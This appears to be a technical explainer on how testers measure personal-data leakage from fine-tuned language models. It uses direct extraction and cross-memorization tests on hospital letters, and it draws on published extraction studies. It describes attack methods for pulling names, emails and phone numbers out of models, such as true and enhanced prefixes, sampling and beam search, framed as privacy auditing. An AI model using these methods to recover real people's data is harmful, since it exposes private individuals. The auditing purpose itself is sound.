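# Direct Extraction and Cross-Memorization Tests for Personal Data in Language Models

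## What the two tests ask, and the background they need

Language models sometimes reproduce parts of their training text, which can include people's names, addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. The problem is most serious when an organisation further trains a general-purpose model on its own files, such as hospital letters, bank documents or customer emails, because much of the information about people in those files was never public. Information that identifies a person or relates to one is *personal data*; the technical literature mostly calls it PII, for personally identifiable information. The direct extraction test and the cross-memorization test measure how much personal data a model reproduces. In both, a tester prompts the model with text from a training document and examines the output, but the tests differ in which outputs they count as a positive result.

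Take an invented case. A German hospital has trained a model on several thousand discharge letters, which a ward sends to a patient's own doctor when the patient goes home. Each letter is one *record*. One of them reads:

> Dear colleague, we report on your patient, who was on our ward from 3 to 9 March 2011. Diagnosis: torn meniscus, right knee. Treatment: keyhole repair on 4 March. History: On admission Mr Albrecht described two years of increasing pain.

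The tester cuts the letter off just before the name, so that it ends "On admission Mr", and uses the remaining text as the prompt. This prompt is the *true prefix*, the text immediately before the personal data in the training record. If the model continues with "Albrecht", the name of the patient in this letter, the output is a hit in both tests. If it continues with "Weber", a name that isn't in this letter but is in another patient's letter in the training set, the output is a miss in the direct extraction test and a hit in the cross-memorization test. This is called a *cross-record hit*. If the model continues with "Tessmer", a name in none of the records, the output is a miss in both tests, however plausible the name looks.

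The direct extraction test prompts the model with a true prefix from a record and counts a hit only if the output contains the data that followed the prefix in that record. The cross-memorization test uses the same prompt and output, but counts a hit if the output matches anything in an *inventory*, the list of all personal data of one type (all the names, say) in the training set. The inventory includes the right answer, so every direct hit is also a hit in the cross-memorization test. The cross-record hits are those that remain after the tester subtracts the direct hits.

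The hit on "Mr Weber" is hard to interpret. Weber is one of the most common surnames in Germany, so a model that was never trained on the letters could easily put it after "Mr". The hit might come from the 2009 letter or just from how common the name is. To tell which, we need to know something about how a model produces a name.

### How a model produces a name

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a longer string is the product of these next-token probabilities:

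$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Names often take up more than one token. For example, the vocabulary might split Albrecht into "Alb" and "recht", and Weber into "We" and "ber". Suppose that after the true prefix, the model gives "Alb" a probability of 0.02 and "We" a probability of 0.05. It then gives "recht" a probability of 0.9 after "Alb", and "ber" a probability of 0.3 after "We". Multiplying the token probabilities gives 0.018 for Albrecht and 0.015 for Weber.

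Turning probabilities into text requires a rule for choosing tokens. Under *greedy decoding* the program always takes the most probable next token, appends it, and repeats. If "We" is the most probable first token here and "ber" the most probable second, greedy decoding produces Weber, even though Albrecht is the more probable name. Under *sampling* the program draws each token at random according to its probability. Each sampled continuation has a 1.8% chance of being Albrecht, so the chance of at least one Albrecht in 32 samples is 1 − 0.982³², or about 44%. The same model with the same prompt may therefore pass or fail depending only on the decoding rule. An *enhanced prefix* is a true prefix with the first character of the target data added. In this example the prompt would then end in "Mr A", which Weber does not fit.

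The probabilities come from training, usually in two stages. In *pre-training*, developers use a very large body of general text, much of it from the web. They adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower a *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next, summed over the text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) observed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the best possible solution to this task is to memorize which token follows every prefix in the training set. Large models do not come close to that on average. Their loss on training text is nearly the same as on text they haven't seen, which had led many people to suppose that they memorized almost nothing. But models do memorize some passages, and the average loss doesn't reveal them.

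*Fine-tuning* is the second stage: further training on a smaller and more specialised set. The *base model* is the model as it stood before fine-tuning on the records under test. In supervised fine-tuning each example has two parts, an input and a target response. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, define a loss that, written out term by term, is

$$L(\theta)=-\big[\log p_\theta(y_1\mid x)+\log p_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)+\log p_\theta(y_3\mid x,y_1,y_2)+\cdots\big]$$

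where *θ* stands for the parameters, *x* for the input and the *y*s for the tokens of the target, in order. The sum runs over the target tokens only. In the hospital's case the input could be the body of the letter and the target the follow-up plan: wound checks, stitches out after two weeks. Mr Albrecht's name is in the input, so no term in the sum measures how well the model predicts "Albrecht" after "Mr".

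His name may still be at risk, because the input affects the model's predictions for the target and through them, as Schwarzschild and colleagues note, the updates to the parameters. Some training runs also include the input in the loss. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which describes a widely used training library, gives target-only loss as the default for data in prompt-and-completion form, with a setting that extends the loss to the full sequence. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that restricting the loss to responses lowered near-verbatim extraction of the training inputs for every model and dataset in its experiments, though malicious training examples could still increase leakage.

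### Memorization, extraction and generalization

*Memorization*, in these tests, means that training on a record has made the model more likely to produce that record's contents. *Extraction* means getting those contents out by prompting the model. *Generalization* is good performance on text outside the training set, which a model achieves by using patterns that also hold in that text. For example, "Mr" is followed by a surname, and in Germany that surname is fairly often Weber.

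Memorization and extraction can each occur without the other. As in the example above, a model may have memorized Albrecht and still print Weber under greedy decoding. Some researchers therefore limit their claims to what a model outputs. The stated aim of *CTIGuardian* (2025), a study of leakage from fine-tuned models, is to assess how much sensitive information leaks, not to measure memorization itself. The opposite case makes test results harder to interpret, because a model can output a string that is in its training data but that it would have produced even without training on it.

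*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two phrases. Any decent model of English will assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second was in its training data. So high probability is poor evidence of memorization unless one compares it with the probability of similar phrases that were not in the training data.

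*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), by Carlini, Lee and colleagues, measured the effect on a large scale. It tested whether models could complete passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, word for word. GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters, which was trained on the Pile, completed about 40%. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on different web pages, completed about 6% of the same passages. Most of the GPT-2 successes were number sequences, stock phrases and repetitions of the same few tokens. Both training sets came largely from the internet, so some of the 6% may be memorized text that appeared in both. Without the comparison, a tester would have attributed all of the 40% to memorization of the Pile.

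"Memorization" has a broad sense and a narrow one. In the broad sense, every trained model memorizes, since it uses past data to make predictions. The survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023) starts from this sense and then recounts a narrower definition, the mutual information between model and training data, conditional on the true distribution. This is what the model reveals about its particular training set beyond what anyone could infer from what such text is generally like. Nobody can compute this for a hospital's letters, because nobody has the true distribution of hospital letters. Testers therefore substitute a reference, such as the base model or comparable data known not to have been in training. *TRAP* (2026), a study of sensitive text in fine-tuning, notes that "the reference decides what counts as memorization."

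How strongly a correct output suggests memorization depends on the type of personal data. A correct ten-digit insurance number is hard to explain without memorization if the prompt did not contain it, but a correct surname may be very weak evidence.

### From canaries to cross-memorization

The first systematic tests avoided the guessing problem by using invented secrets. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues trained models on data containing *canaries*, made-up records that each include a secret the tester knows. In one experiment, they added a single sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result, stopping before it overfitted. When prompted with the sentence up to "078-", the model produced the remaining digits under greedy decoding. It could not have learned them from the financial news. For secrets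 that are harder to extract, they devised a measure called *exposure*, which is higher when the true secret ranks nearer the top of all possible secrets.

Canaries give clean evidence, but only about records the tester wrote. As Schwarzschild and colleagues say, it is still uncertain how far this evidence applies to real records.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* describes an attack that recovered real training text from GPT-2. Carlini and colleagues generated 200,000 samples with each of three methods, ranked them by six measures of how likely they were to be memorized, and examined 1,800 candidates by hand. OpenAI helped check the candidates against the original data, and 604 proved to be memorized training text. Private people's names appeared in 46 of these and contact details in 32, half of which belonged to private individuals. The study showed that extraction was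 practical, but because it searched for whatever the model would output, it could not measure what share of the training set was at risk.

Its definition also had a hole in it. A string *s* of *N* tokens was extractable if there was *any* prefix *c* for which *s* was the most probable continuation of that length:

$$s \leftarrow \underset{s':\,|s'|=N}{\arg\max}\; f_\theta(s'\mid c)$$

Here *f* gives the model's probability for a continuation. A prefix can be an instruction to repeat a sentence, followed by that sentence. Read literally, the definition would therefore count any sentence as stored in a model that follows such instructions. The researchers knew this and kept their prompts short.

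*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* restricts the prefix to text from the training data. Under its definition, a string is extractable with *k* tokens of context if some prefix of that length directly precedes it in the training data and the model produces the string from that prefix under greedy decoding. If the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", the tester prompts with the first four words and looks for the number. This is essentially the direct extraction test, which lets a tester check a sample of records and report a rate, whereas the earlier attack could only turn up individual examples. A training prefix may still contain the answer, as when an email address before a name spells out the name.

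In the same paper, Carlini and colleagues tried a forerunner of the second test. This looser test counted an output as memorized if the prompt and its continuation occurred together *anywhere* in the training set. Among passages repeated 100 times, 32.6% of outputs met this standard, against 15.8% that matched the expected continuation, so the stricter test missed about half of the reproduced text. They did not use the looser test in their other experiments because searching the whole training set took too much computation.

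Neither count measures whether an outsider could extract a particular person's data. In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) distinguished two abilities. A model has *memorized* an item if it produces the item when given a prefix from the training data. It can *associate* the item with its owner if it produces the item from a prompt written without access to the training data, typically one containing the owner's name. They tested GPT-Neo models on 3,238 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public archive of a failed energy company's email. The largest model produced 285 addresses (8.80%) correctly when prompted with the 200 tokens before each address. When the prompt gave the owner's name and the address's domain was unknown, the best prompt recovered 1.24% of the addresses and most recovered well under 0.5%.

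All but 42 of the 285 followed standard patterns for email addresses, so the model may have guessed some of them. To account for this, Huang and colleagues left out Enron's own addresses, which anyone can construct from a name, and ran their best name-only prompt on addresses that were not in the training corpus. Accuracy fell from 1.24% to 0.19%, so pattern-following explains some of the hits but probably not most. A follow-up, *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023), found strong association on common knowledge and again much weaker association on emails. The direct extraction test measures memorization in Huang and colleagues' sense. A high score shows what a model can release to people who already have the surrounding text, who are only some of the people with access to the model.

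Fine-tuning on private files came into the picture with Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, who fine-tuned GPT-2 models on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare providers. They sorted attacks by what the attacker has to start with:

- In *extraction* the attacker has only the model and tries to recover any personal data from the training set. The score is the share of all such data recovered.
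- In *reconstruction* the attacker has a sentence with the personal data blanked out, and must fill the blank with the right item.
- In *inference* the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right one.

The direct extraction test is a simple form of reconstruction that uses only the text before the blank. The cross-memorization test combines reconstruction with extraction. The tester supplies the true context, as in reconstruction, but counts any item in the training set as a success, as in extraction.

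Lukas and colleagues also give a reason to care about hits in the wrong context. If a model's training set consists of notes on cancer patients, a patient's name in the output is a disclosure in itself, whichever letter prompted it. To do harm with it, an attacker must be able to tell real patients from made-up ones, which is far from certain. In Lukas and colleagues' extraction attack on the court cases, about 30% of the personal data produced by the largest model they sampled was in the training set. They tried to exclude whatever the public model could already produce before fine-tuning, reasoning that such output reveals nothing about the private files.

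Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) introduced the two tests in their present form in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They studied personal data that appears only in the inputs of fine-tuning examples and is irrelevant to the task. They fine-tuned models to classify synthetic financial documents, extract facts about tumours from 2,553 real pathology reports, and write follow-up plans for 26,306 real discharge letters. Both sets of real records came from a Munich hospital. They masked any personal data in the follow-up plans. They call prompting with a true prefix the *true-prefix attack* and define success by the 2020 formula, but restrict *c* to the text that actually preceded the data.

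Szep and colleagues say that personal data is absent from the targets, but they don't say whether the loss skipped the input tokens. They trained with the Hugging Face library, which can do either. If the loss covered the full sequence, the model was trained directly to predict each name from the words before it, and "input-only" describes only where the name appears in the task, not how the model learned it. Their leakage figures may therefore not apply to a hospital that computes its loss on targets alone.

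Their second contribution is the cross-memorization setting, which compares each output with all personal data of the same kind in the dataset. This is looser than the whole-set search of 2022, which required the prompt and the continuation to occur together. Here a surname alone counts as a match, whichever letter it comes from and whatever words precede it, so matches without memorization are more likely. Their figures for patient names in the discharge letters show how large this effect can be. A fine-tuned model with one direct hit had 1,604 hits in the cross-memorization test, while its base model, which had not been fine-tuned on the letters, had 1,940.

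## Preparing the records and running the direct extraction test

The direct extraction test requires the training records and the exact position of every piece of personal data in them. The steps that follow are simple, but each involves choices, and some of those choices change the number of extracted items more than fine-tuning does.

### Labelling the personal data

Szep and colleagues used three sets of records and obtained the labels for each in a different way.

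The first is GretelAI-Financial, a public dataset of machine-generated financial documents with labeled personal data. Szep and colleagues dropped eight document classes with rigid layouts, all documents with a quality score under 90 out of 100, and texts in which the generator had left phrases such as "I'm a language model". About 30,000 texts in seven languages remained. They contain 121,493 pieces of personal data, of which 51,206 are distinct. Some are generic values such as "John Doe", which a model can produce without having seen any of these documents.

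The second set, 2,553 German pathology reports on bone and soft-tissue tumours from 2020 to 2023, was small enough to label by hand. With help from medical professionals, the researchers marked names, serial numbers, contact details, dates and locations.

The third set consists of 26,306 German discharge letters from 1996 to 2014. For these they built a pipeline:

1. Search patterns pick out phone numbers, dates, post codes, websites, email addresses and names that follow a title.
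2. A language model, Llama 4 Scout, reads each letter and lists the personal data in it.
3. The same model reviews the list, tags likely false positives and checks for items that it has slightly reworded, because a program can't locate a reworded item in the text.
4. People look through the results for anything missed.
5. A program finds the exact character positions of each item in the letter.

Llama 4 Scout found nearly all the names but also listed many things that weren't names, which is why its output needed review. When the pipeline appeared to have missed an item, the item was almost always already on the list in a slightly different form. Szep and colleagues give no error rate for the final labels.

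Their patterns for names match "Prof." and "Dr." as well as "Herr" and "Frau", and the sample letter they print ends with three doctors' names. The names in their results therefore belong to staff as well as patients, which matters when a few names account for most of the hits.

Labelling mistakes can make the count too low, because the tester never prompts for a name that has no label, or too high, because the model may reproduce a labelled item that isn't personal data. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, labelled web text with search patterns and checked a sample of the matches by hand. Their figures imply that about 77% of the email address matches were real, but only about 22% of the US phone number matches. One false match was 2147483647, the largest signed 32-bit integer, which programmers often write and which begins with a Dallas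 area code. For their memorization test, Subramani and colleagues used only the 483 items they had confirmed by hand.

### Cutting the true prefix

A name that occurs three times in a letter has three different true prefixes, so the labels must record the position of each occurrence as well as the name.

Szep and colleagues settled on a prefix of 50 tokens. In their experiments, extraction rose sharply as they lengthened the prefix from 25 to 50 tokens, and gained little after that. In earlier work on pre-training data, Carlini and colleagues found no such levelling off. Their six-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the test passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. They concluded that an auditor needs long prompts, because a model reproduces some memorized text only when given a long stretch of the original. But an attacker is unlikely to have 450 tokens of someone's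 hospital letter word for word.

A longer prefix also makes guessing easier. On the synthetic texts, Szep and colleagues' base model improved with prefixes of up to 100 tokens, even without the fine-tuning. On the discharge letters, its performance levelled off between 50 and 100 tokens and sometimes worsened with longer prefixes. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) compared passages from a model's training set with similar passages from outside it. Longer prefixes helped the model recover both. The gap between them, which suggests memorization, was already clear at 16 tokens, peaked near 32 and then narrowed. Those passages were general text and code, not personal data, so the result does not support recommending 32 tokens for hospital letters. A tester who gets more hits with a longer prefix should run the base model at the same length before attributing the increase to memorization.

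Cutting the record before a space, rather than after it, also avoids a problem with tokenization. Most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, attach a space to the word after it, so "Mr Albrecht" is normally split into "Mr" and " Albrecht". If the prompt ends in "Mr" plus a space, the model has to continue with "Albrecht" without its leading space, a pattern that rarely appears in its training data. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, call this the *partial token problem*.

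Different models' tokenizers split the same text differently, so Szep and colleagues measured all their prefixes with the Llama 3.2 1B tokenizer and gave every model the same text. The number of tokens varies slightly between models, but each model gets the same information.

### Generating a continuation

Szep and colleagues adopted a formula that counts a piece of personal data as extractable if, after its true prefix, it is the most probable of all continuations of the same length. Testers cannot check every continuation, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ continuations of three tokens. They use greedy decoding instead, which *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes as a deterministic approximation of the most likely sequence.

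The approximation can fail, as it did with Weber and Albrecht in the invented hospital letter. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) has an example in which the two sequences part ways at the second token:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | A: 0.5 | B: 0.4 | C: 0.4 | end: 0.6 | 0.048 |
| Better sequence | A: 0.5 | C: 0.3 | B: 0.6 | end: 0.6 | 0.054 |

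At step 2, greedy decoding picks B because 0.4 is more than 0.3. But C leads to a much more probable third token, which makes the sequence with C more probable overall. If that sequence were a patient's name, the name would be extractable according to the formula, but the test would miss it.

*Beam search* comes closer to the formula. It keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial continuations at each step, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) explains. Carlini and colleagues compared greedy decoding with a beam search that kept 100 candidates. The two methods gave the same output only 45% of the time, but beam search extracted just under two percentage points more on average, and 5.6 at most. This suggests that greedy decoding is adequate for the 50-token passages they studied, but it may not be for names. A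 model that has learned a long passage well usually gives each next token a high probability, so greedy decoding can reproduce the passage. A surname after "Mr" competes with other surnames, so greedy decoding is more likely to miss it. For such short items, beam search takes little enough compute to run as a check.

With greedy decoding, anyone can repeat the test and get the same count. Szep and colleagues also sampled 32 continuations per prefix, which gave each name more chances to appear.

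They let the model generate up to 25 tokens and searched the whole output for the name. This search is looser than the formula, which compares only the first few tokens. If the model continued the Albrecht letter with "Weber came with his neighbour, Mr Albrecht", the search would count it but the formula would not. The longer output is useful because a title or first name often comes before the surname, and an address may need many tokens. A much higher limit, though, would make the model more likely to produce the right name by accident.

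### Matching the output

The program then removes irrelevant formatting differences, such as spacing, and looks for the target data. Szep and colleagues used different rules for different types of data.

For the synthetic texts, Szep and colleagues required an *exact match*, meaning that the normalized output had to contain the target as an unbroken string. This rule is easy to explain and repeat. However, it would reject "Dr. K. Albrecht" if the letter had "Dr. Klaus Albrecht", although most readers would consider him identified. It can also produce false matches, because a search for the surname "Ott" will find it inside "Otto". They discarded items under three characters, which helps with this but would not have removed "Ott".

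For names and addresses in the real records, Szep and colleagues used *fuzzy matching*, which scores how similar two strings are and here accepts any score of 90% or higher. The score depends on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other. One wrong letter lowers the score by 20 points in a five-letter name but by only 6 in a 17-character name. "Christina Lehmann" therefore matches "Christine Lehmann" at 94%, although they may well be two different patients, while "Meier" for "Meyer" scores 80% and fails, even if it is a misspelling of the same person's name. They chose this rule so that abbreviations and missing parts would still count, but "K. Albrecht" scores only about 80% against "Klaus Albrecht" in a plain comparison, so the threshold excludes some of the cases they wanted to catch.

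The result also depends on which comparison function the tester picks. Szep and colleagues used thefuzz, a library from SeatGeek that offers several. In an example from its documentation, two sentences that differ only in the order of two words score 91 in the plain comparison and 100 in one that sorts the words first. A tester who reports "90% similarity" should also name the function.

Phone numbers, post codes and other purely numerical data were compared using *digits-only matching*, which first strips everything except digits. "089-3563-2785" then matches "(089) 3563 2785", but not the same number in international form, "+49 89 3563 2785", because the country code has replaced the leading zero. Dates can produce false matches. In German notation, 1 November 2011 may appear as 1.11.2011 and 11 January 2011 as 11.1.2011, and both reduce to 1112011. Padding days and months to two digits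 before stripping the dots prevents this. Email and web addresses had to match exactly, because one wrong character makes it someone else's address or one that does not exist.

The tester then counts the hits in two ways. The *total* is the number of prompts that produced the right data, and the *unique count* is the number of different pieces of data among those hits. The unique count usually goes in parentheses after the total, so 25 (15) means that 25 prompts worked and yielded 15 different names.

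### Names extracted from the three sets

Szep and colleagues focused on names, which vary more than other personal data and are hard to find with search patterns. They ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model with one billion parameters.

In Szep and colleagues' initial runs on the synthetic texts, the share extracted rose from 10.0% before fine-tuning to 11.3% after. Their later counts show a smaller change. Total name hits rose about 6%, from 3,402 to 3,601, while the number of different names fell slightly, from 1,758 to 1,720. In both sets of results, the model achieved most of its score before fine-tuning. Stock names explain some of this, and names that appeared earlier in the prompt may too. Email and street addresses are a clearer sign of memorization. Correct email addresses rose from 2,176 to 2,695, and correct street addresses from 577 to 990. The count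 for company names fell from 3,092 to 2,892, although Szep and colleagues write that fine-tuning increased leakage across all types in this dataset.

The pathology reports produced no direct hits on names at all, before or after fine-tuning.

For the discharge letters they tested seven models, each with the true prefix and with the enhanced prefix, which adds the first character of the name:

| Model | True prefix, before | True prefix, after | Enhanced prefix, before | Enhanced prefix, after |
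|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 (6) | 6 (5) | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13 (13) | 8 (7) | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4 (3) | 3 (3) | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12 (7) | 19 (13) | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 51 (39) | 40 (32) | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3 (3) | 7 (3) | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |

With the true prefix alone, fine-tuning raised the total in two of the seven models, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in three. The counts are tiny for a dataset with tens of thousands of names. Within a family, larger models generally have more hits, both before and after fine-tuning. A tester who saw only the "after" column for Gemma 3 12B would report 40 leaked names, although the base model had already produced 51 before fine-tuning.

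The letters may still have affected the models. Szep and colleagues also computed the probability that Llama 3.2 1B gave to each token of the true names, and found that these probabilities were clearly higher and less spread out after fine-tuning. The model may have memorized the names, or it may have learned how names are distributed in this hospital's letters. Telling these apart would require a comparison with names from letters outside the training set. Greedy decoding outputs a name only if each of its tokens is the most probable next token, so a name can become much more probable without producing a hit.

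The masked follow-up plans also complicate the direct test, because they taught the model to write placeholders. Its outputs contained 1,788 placeholders before fine-tuning and 4,507 after. When the model writes a placeholder where a name would go, the test records a miss, even if the model has memorized the name.

Other types of data in the letters show how many direct hits can come from guessing. Across all types, hits fell from 2,148 to 1,378 after fine-tuning, or from 0.93% to 0.60% of the labelled items. Almost all of the drop came from post codes, where hits fell from 775 to 30. The base model's 775 hits included only 19 different post codes, as one would expect if it kept guessing a few common codes for the region. Correct dates barely changed, from 1,339 to 1,342.

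### Total hits, unique hits and repeated runs

The most striking change in the table is the rise from 25 to 91 hits for Llama 3.2 1B with the enhanced prefix after fine-tuning. The number of unique names stays at 15, so each name came up about six times on average after fine-tuning. This could happen if, for instance, a head of department signs hundreds of letters and the model learns to continue "Prof. Dr." with his name. Every letter he signed is then another chance for a hit.

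In an extreme case from the same study, Szep and colleagues tested a form of regularization, an extra term in the training loss meant to discourage the model from memorizing names. With the true prefix, the resulting model had 2,006 hits but only 17 different names, compared with one hit for ordinary fine-tuning. The method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning by either count, but the gap was far larger in total hits than in unique names.

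The total shows how often an attacker's prompt would work. The unique count is closer to the number of people affected, but it isn't exact, since two patients may both be called Weber. A list of the most frequent names among the hits, with their counts, would show whether a high total comes from a handful of doctors.

The 91 is also unusually high. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned the same model five times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. With the enhanced prefix, the five models had 91, 36, 29, 36 and 36 hits, a mean of 45.6 with a standard deviation of 25.6. The table shows the first run, and the other four average about 34. All five runs are above the base model's 25, so fine-tuning probably did raise the total, but by much less than the table shows. The unique counts ranged from 12 to 15, compared with 15 for the base model. With the true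 prefix alone, the five runs had between zero and two hits.

### What the added first letter does

An enhanced prefix can make the model output a memorized name that another name would otherwise displace, as Weber displaces Albrecht in the hospital example. Szep and colleagues take the large increase in hits as a sign that greedy decoding often needs a stronger cue to produce memorized names.

But the letter helps a model that has memorized nothing as well. Suppose the base model gives Albrecht a probability of 0.2% after "Mr", and all surnames beginning with A together 4%. Once the prompt contains the A, only those surnames are left, and the probability of Albrecht becomes

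$$\Pr(\text{Albrecht}\mid \text{A})=\frac{0.002}{0.04}=0.05$$

That is 25 times as high, without any knowledge of the discharge letter. If Albrecht is also the most common surname starting with A, greedy decoding may produce it after every such prompt and be right whenever the patient's surname is Albrecht. In Szep and colleagues' results, adding the initial raised the number of hits for every base model. Llama 3.2 1B went from 1 hit to 25 before any fine-tuning on discharge letters. Its 91 hits after fine-tuning should therefore be compared with those 25, not with the single hit from the true prefix.

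The added letter also usually cuts a token in two, which brings back the partial token problem. If the tokenizer splits Albrecht into "Alb" and "recht", the model has hardly ever seen "A" as a token by itself followed by "lbrecht". Xu and colleagues measured how much such cuts reduce accuracy by asking models to repeat a sentence given in the prompt. With German sentences, Qwen3-32B continued correctly 89% of the time when the prompt ended between tokens and 16% when it ended inside one. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and Xu and colleagues suspect this is because larger models have learned the tokenizer's usual splits more thoroughly.

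The enhanced prefix gives the model a hint but also makes that hint harder to use. The difficulty depends on how the tokenizer splits each name, which makes comparisons between names and between model families less reliable. A tester can avoid the problem by ending the prompt at "Mr" and allowing only continuations whose text starts with "A". Xu and colleagues tested one such method, ByteSampler, which considers every way of splitting the prompt into tokens, and it brought accuracy to 100%. A simpler method, which removes the last token and requires the model to regenerate its text, reached 83% in German.

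### Differences between languages

Szep and colleagues used the synthetic texts to compare languages within a single model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on all seven languages together, repeated the training with three seeds, and measured extraction for each language. English and Spanish had the highest rates. German, Italian and Swedish were about three to four percentage points lower, and Dutch and French fell in between. The differences were consistent across the three seeds and far too large to be due to chance.

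They explain this by saying that memorization depends on language. But they compared only fine-tuned models, and a base model trained on far more English than Swedish may be better at guessing English names. Measuring the base model's extraction rate in each language would help distinguish between these explanations. The texts are also synthetic, as Szep and colleagues point out, and the generator may have used a narrower range of names in some languages than in others.

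English data is a poor source for a German hospital's expected rate, because the gap between languages here is larger than the 1.3-point gap between the fine-tuned model and its base model in the initial runs.

### The same test on pre-training data

*Personal Information Parroting* applies the direct extraction test to what models learned in pre-training. Subramani and colleagues used Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, so they could look up the exact text that preceded each piece of personal data in training. For each of their 483 confirmed items, they prompted the models with up to 80 tokens of that text, generated a continuation with greedy decoding, and compared it with the original.

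The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, reproduced 2.7%. The largest model's rates were 19.6% for email addresses, 14.2% for IP addresses (the numerical addresses of devices on the internet), 3.3% for phone numbers without the country code, and 4.9% for phone numbers with it. The phone percentages represent only 2 hits among 61 numbers and 4 among 81, too few to support a claim about how phone leakage changes with model size.

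Subramani and colleagues also gave partial credit. Their *ParrotScore* compares the output *s*₁ with the true data *s*₂:

$$\text{ParrotScore}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{|s_2|}$$

Here *d* is the number of single-character edits between the two strings, and |*s*₂| is the length of the true data. If the output is longer than the true data, the program scores every stretch of the output that has the same length as the true data and keeps the best score. A score of 1 means an exact reproduction. Even with a prefix of 10 tokens, the largest model averaged 0.34, which the researchers interpreted as widespread memorization.

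An average like this is hard to interpret, because a wrong answer can score well. If the true address is anna.roth@web.de and the model writes anna.lang@web.de, four of the 16 characters differ and the score is 0.75, although the address belongs to somebody else. The researchers' separate counts for parts of the data are more informative. The largest model got the area code right for about 20% of the phone numbers without a country code, but the whole number for only 3.3%. An area code may reveal roughly where someone lives, but there are only a few hundred of them, so some of the correct answers are probably guesses.

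Maricato tested the same models on other documents from the Pile and got similar figures. He chose 300 documents with an email address and 200 with a phone number, and sampled 32 continuations for each. The 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced 26.7% of the email addresses at least once. *Personal Information Parroting* reported a lower rate, 19.6%, as expected with one attempt instead of 32, though the documents also differed. Maricato then repeated each query with a prefix from an unrelated context and discarded any address that the model also produced there, such as one that appears all over the web. After this check, 21.3% of the email addresses and 9.5% of the phone numbers still counted as reproduced.

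Maricato attributed a leak to the specific document in 35.8% of cases in code and similar technical text, compared with 12.1% in ordinary prose. The rate over all 500 documents rose from 5.6% for a model with 410 million parameters to 16.6% for the largest model. The share of documents whose data also came up in the wrong context stayed at about 6% across model sizes, so the increase with size doesn't come from larger models printing common addresses more often.

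These rates are far above those for names in the discharge letters, but the experiments differ in several ways. Pythia's pre-training loss covered every token of the Pile, so the models learned directly to predict each email address from the text before it. The same is true of the names in the discharge letters only if the loss included the inputs. Email addresses are also more distinctive than surnames, and the ones in the Pile may occur on many web pages.

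Fine-tuned and pre-trained models also allow different comparisons. For a model fine-tuned on hospital letters, the tester can use the base model to estimate, at least roughly, how well guessing works. A pre-trained model has no such baseline because it produces only noise before training. Subramani and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained on other text, so their 13.6% is a rate of correct reproduction that includes any addresses the model could have worked out from a name in the prompt.

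## Running the cross-memorization test

The cross-memorization test reuses the saved continuations from the direct extraction test, so it needs no new prompts or outputs. The tester scores these continuations against the inventory instead of the single correct answer. The scoring is easy, but the result is harder to interpret because a long list of names matches many outputs by accident.

### The counting rule

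Number the prompts from 1 to *n*. Let *s*ᵢ be the data that followed prompt *i* in its record, *o*ᵢ the model's output, and *V* the inventory for that type of data. The matching rule *m*(*s*, *o*) equals 1 if the output contains the data and 0 if it doesn't. The number of direct hits *D* and the number of hits in the cross-memorization test *X* are then

$$D=\sum_{i=1}^{n} m(s_i,o_i)\qquad\qquad X=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{v\in V} m(v,o_i)$$

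The maximum is 1 if any inventory entry matches, so each output scores at most one hit, however many names it contains. The inventory includes the correct answer *s*ᵢ, so the maximum is at least *m*(*s*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ). *X* is therefore at least *D*, and *X* − *D* is the number of cross-record hits.

The cross-memorization test is certain to find at least as many hits as the direct test only if both use the same outputs and the same matching rule, and the inventory contains every correct answer. A tester who uses fuzzy matching for the direct test and a quicker exact lookup for the inventory could get fewer hits in the second test.

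The inequality also helps interpret published counts. Szep and colleagues don't say whether they ran the cross-memorization test on the greedy outputs or the 32 sampled ones. For the pathology reports, sampling from the base model produced 72 direct hits on names, while the main results list only 6 hits in the cross-memorization test. The same outputs can't produce both numbers, so the 6 hits almost certainly came from the greedy outputs.

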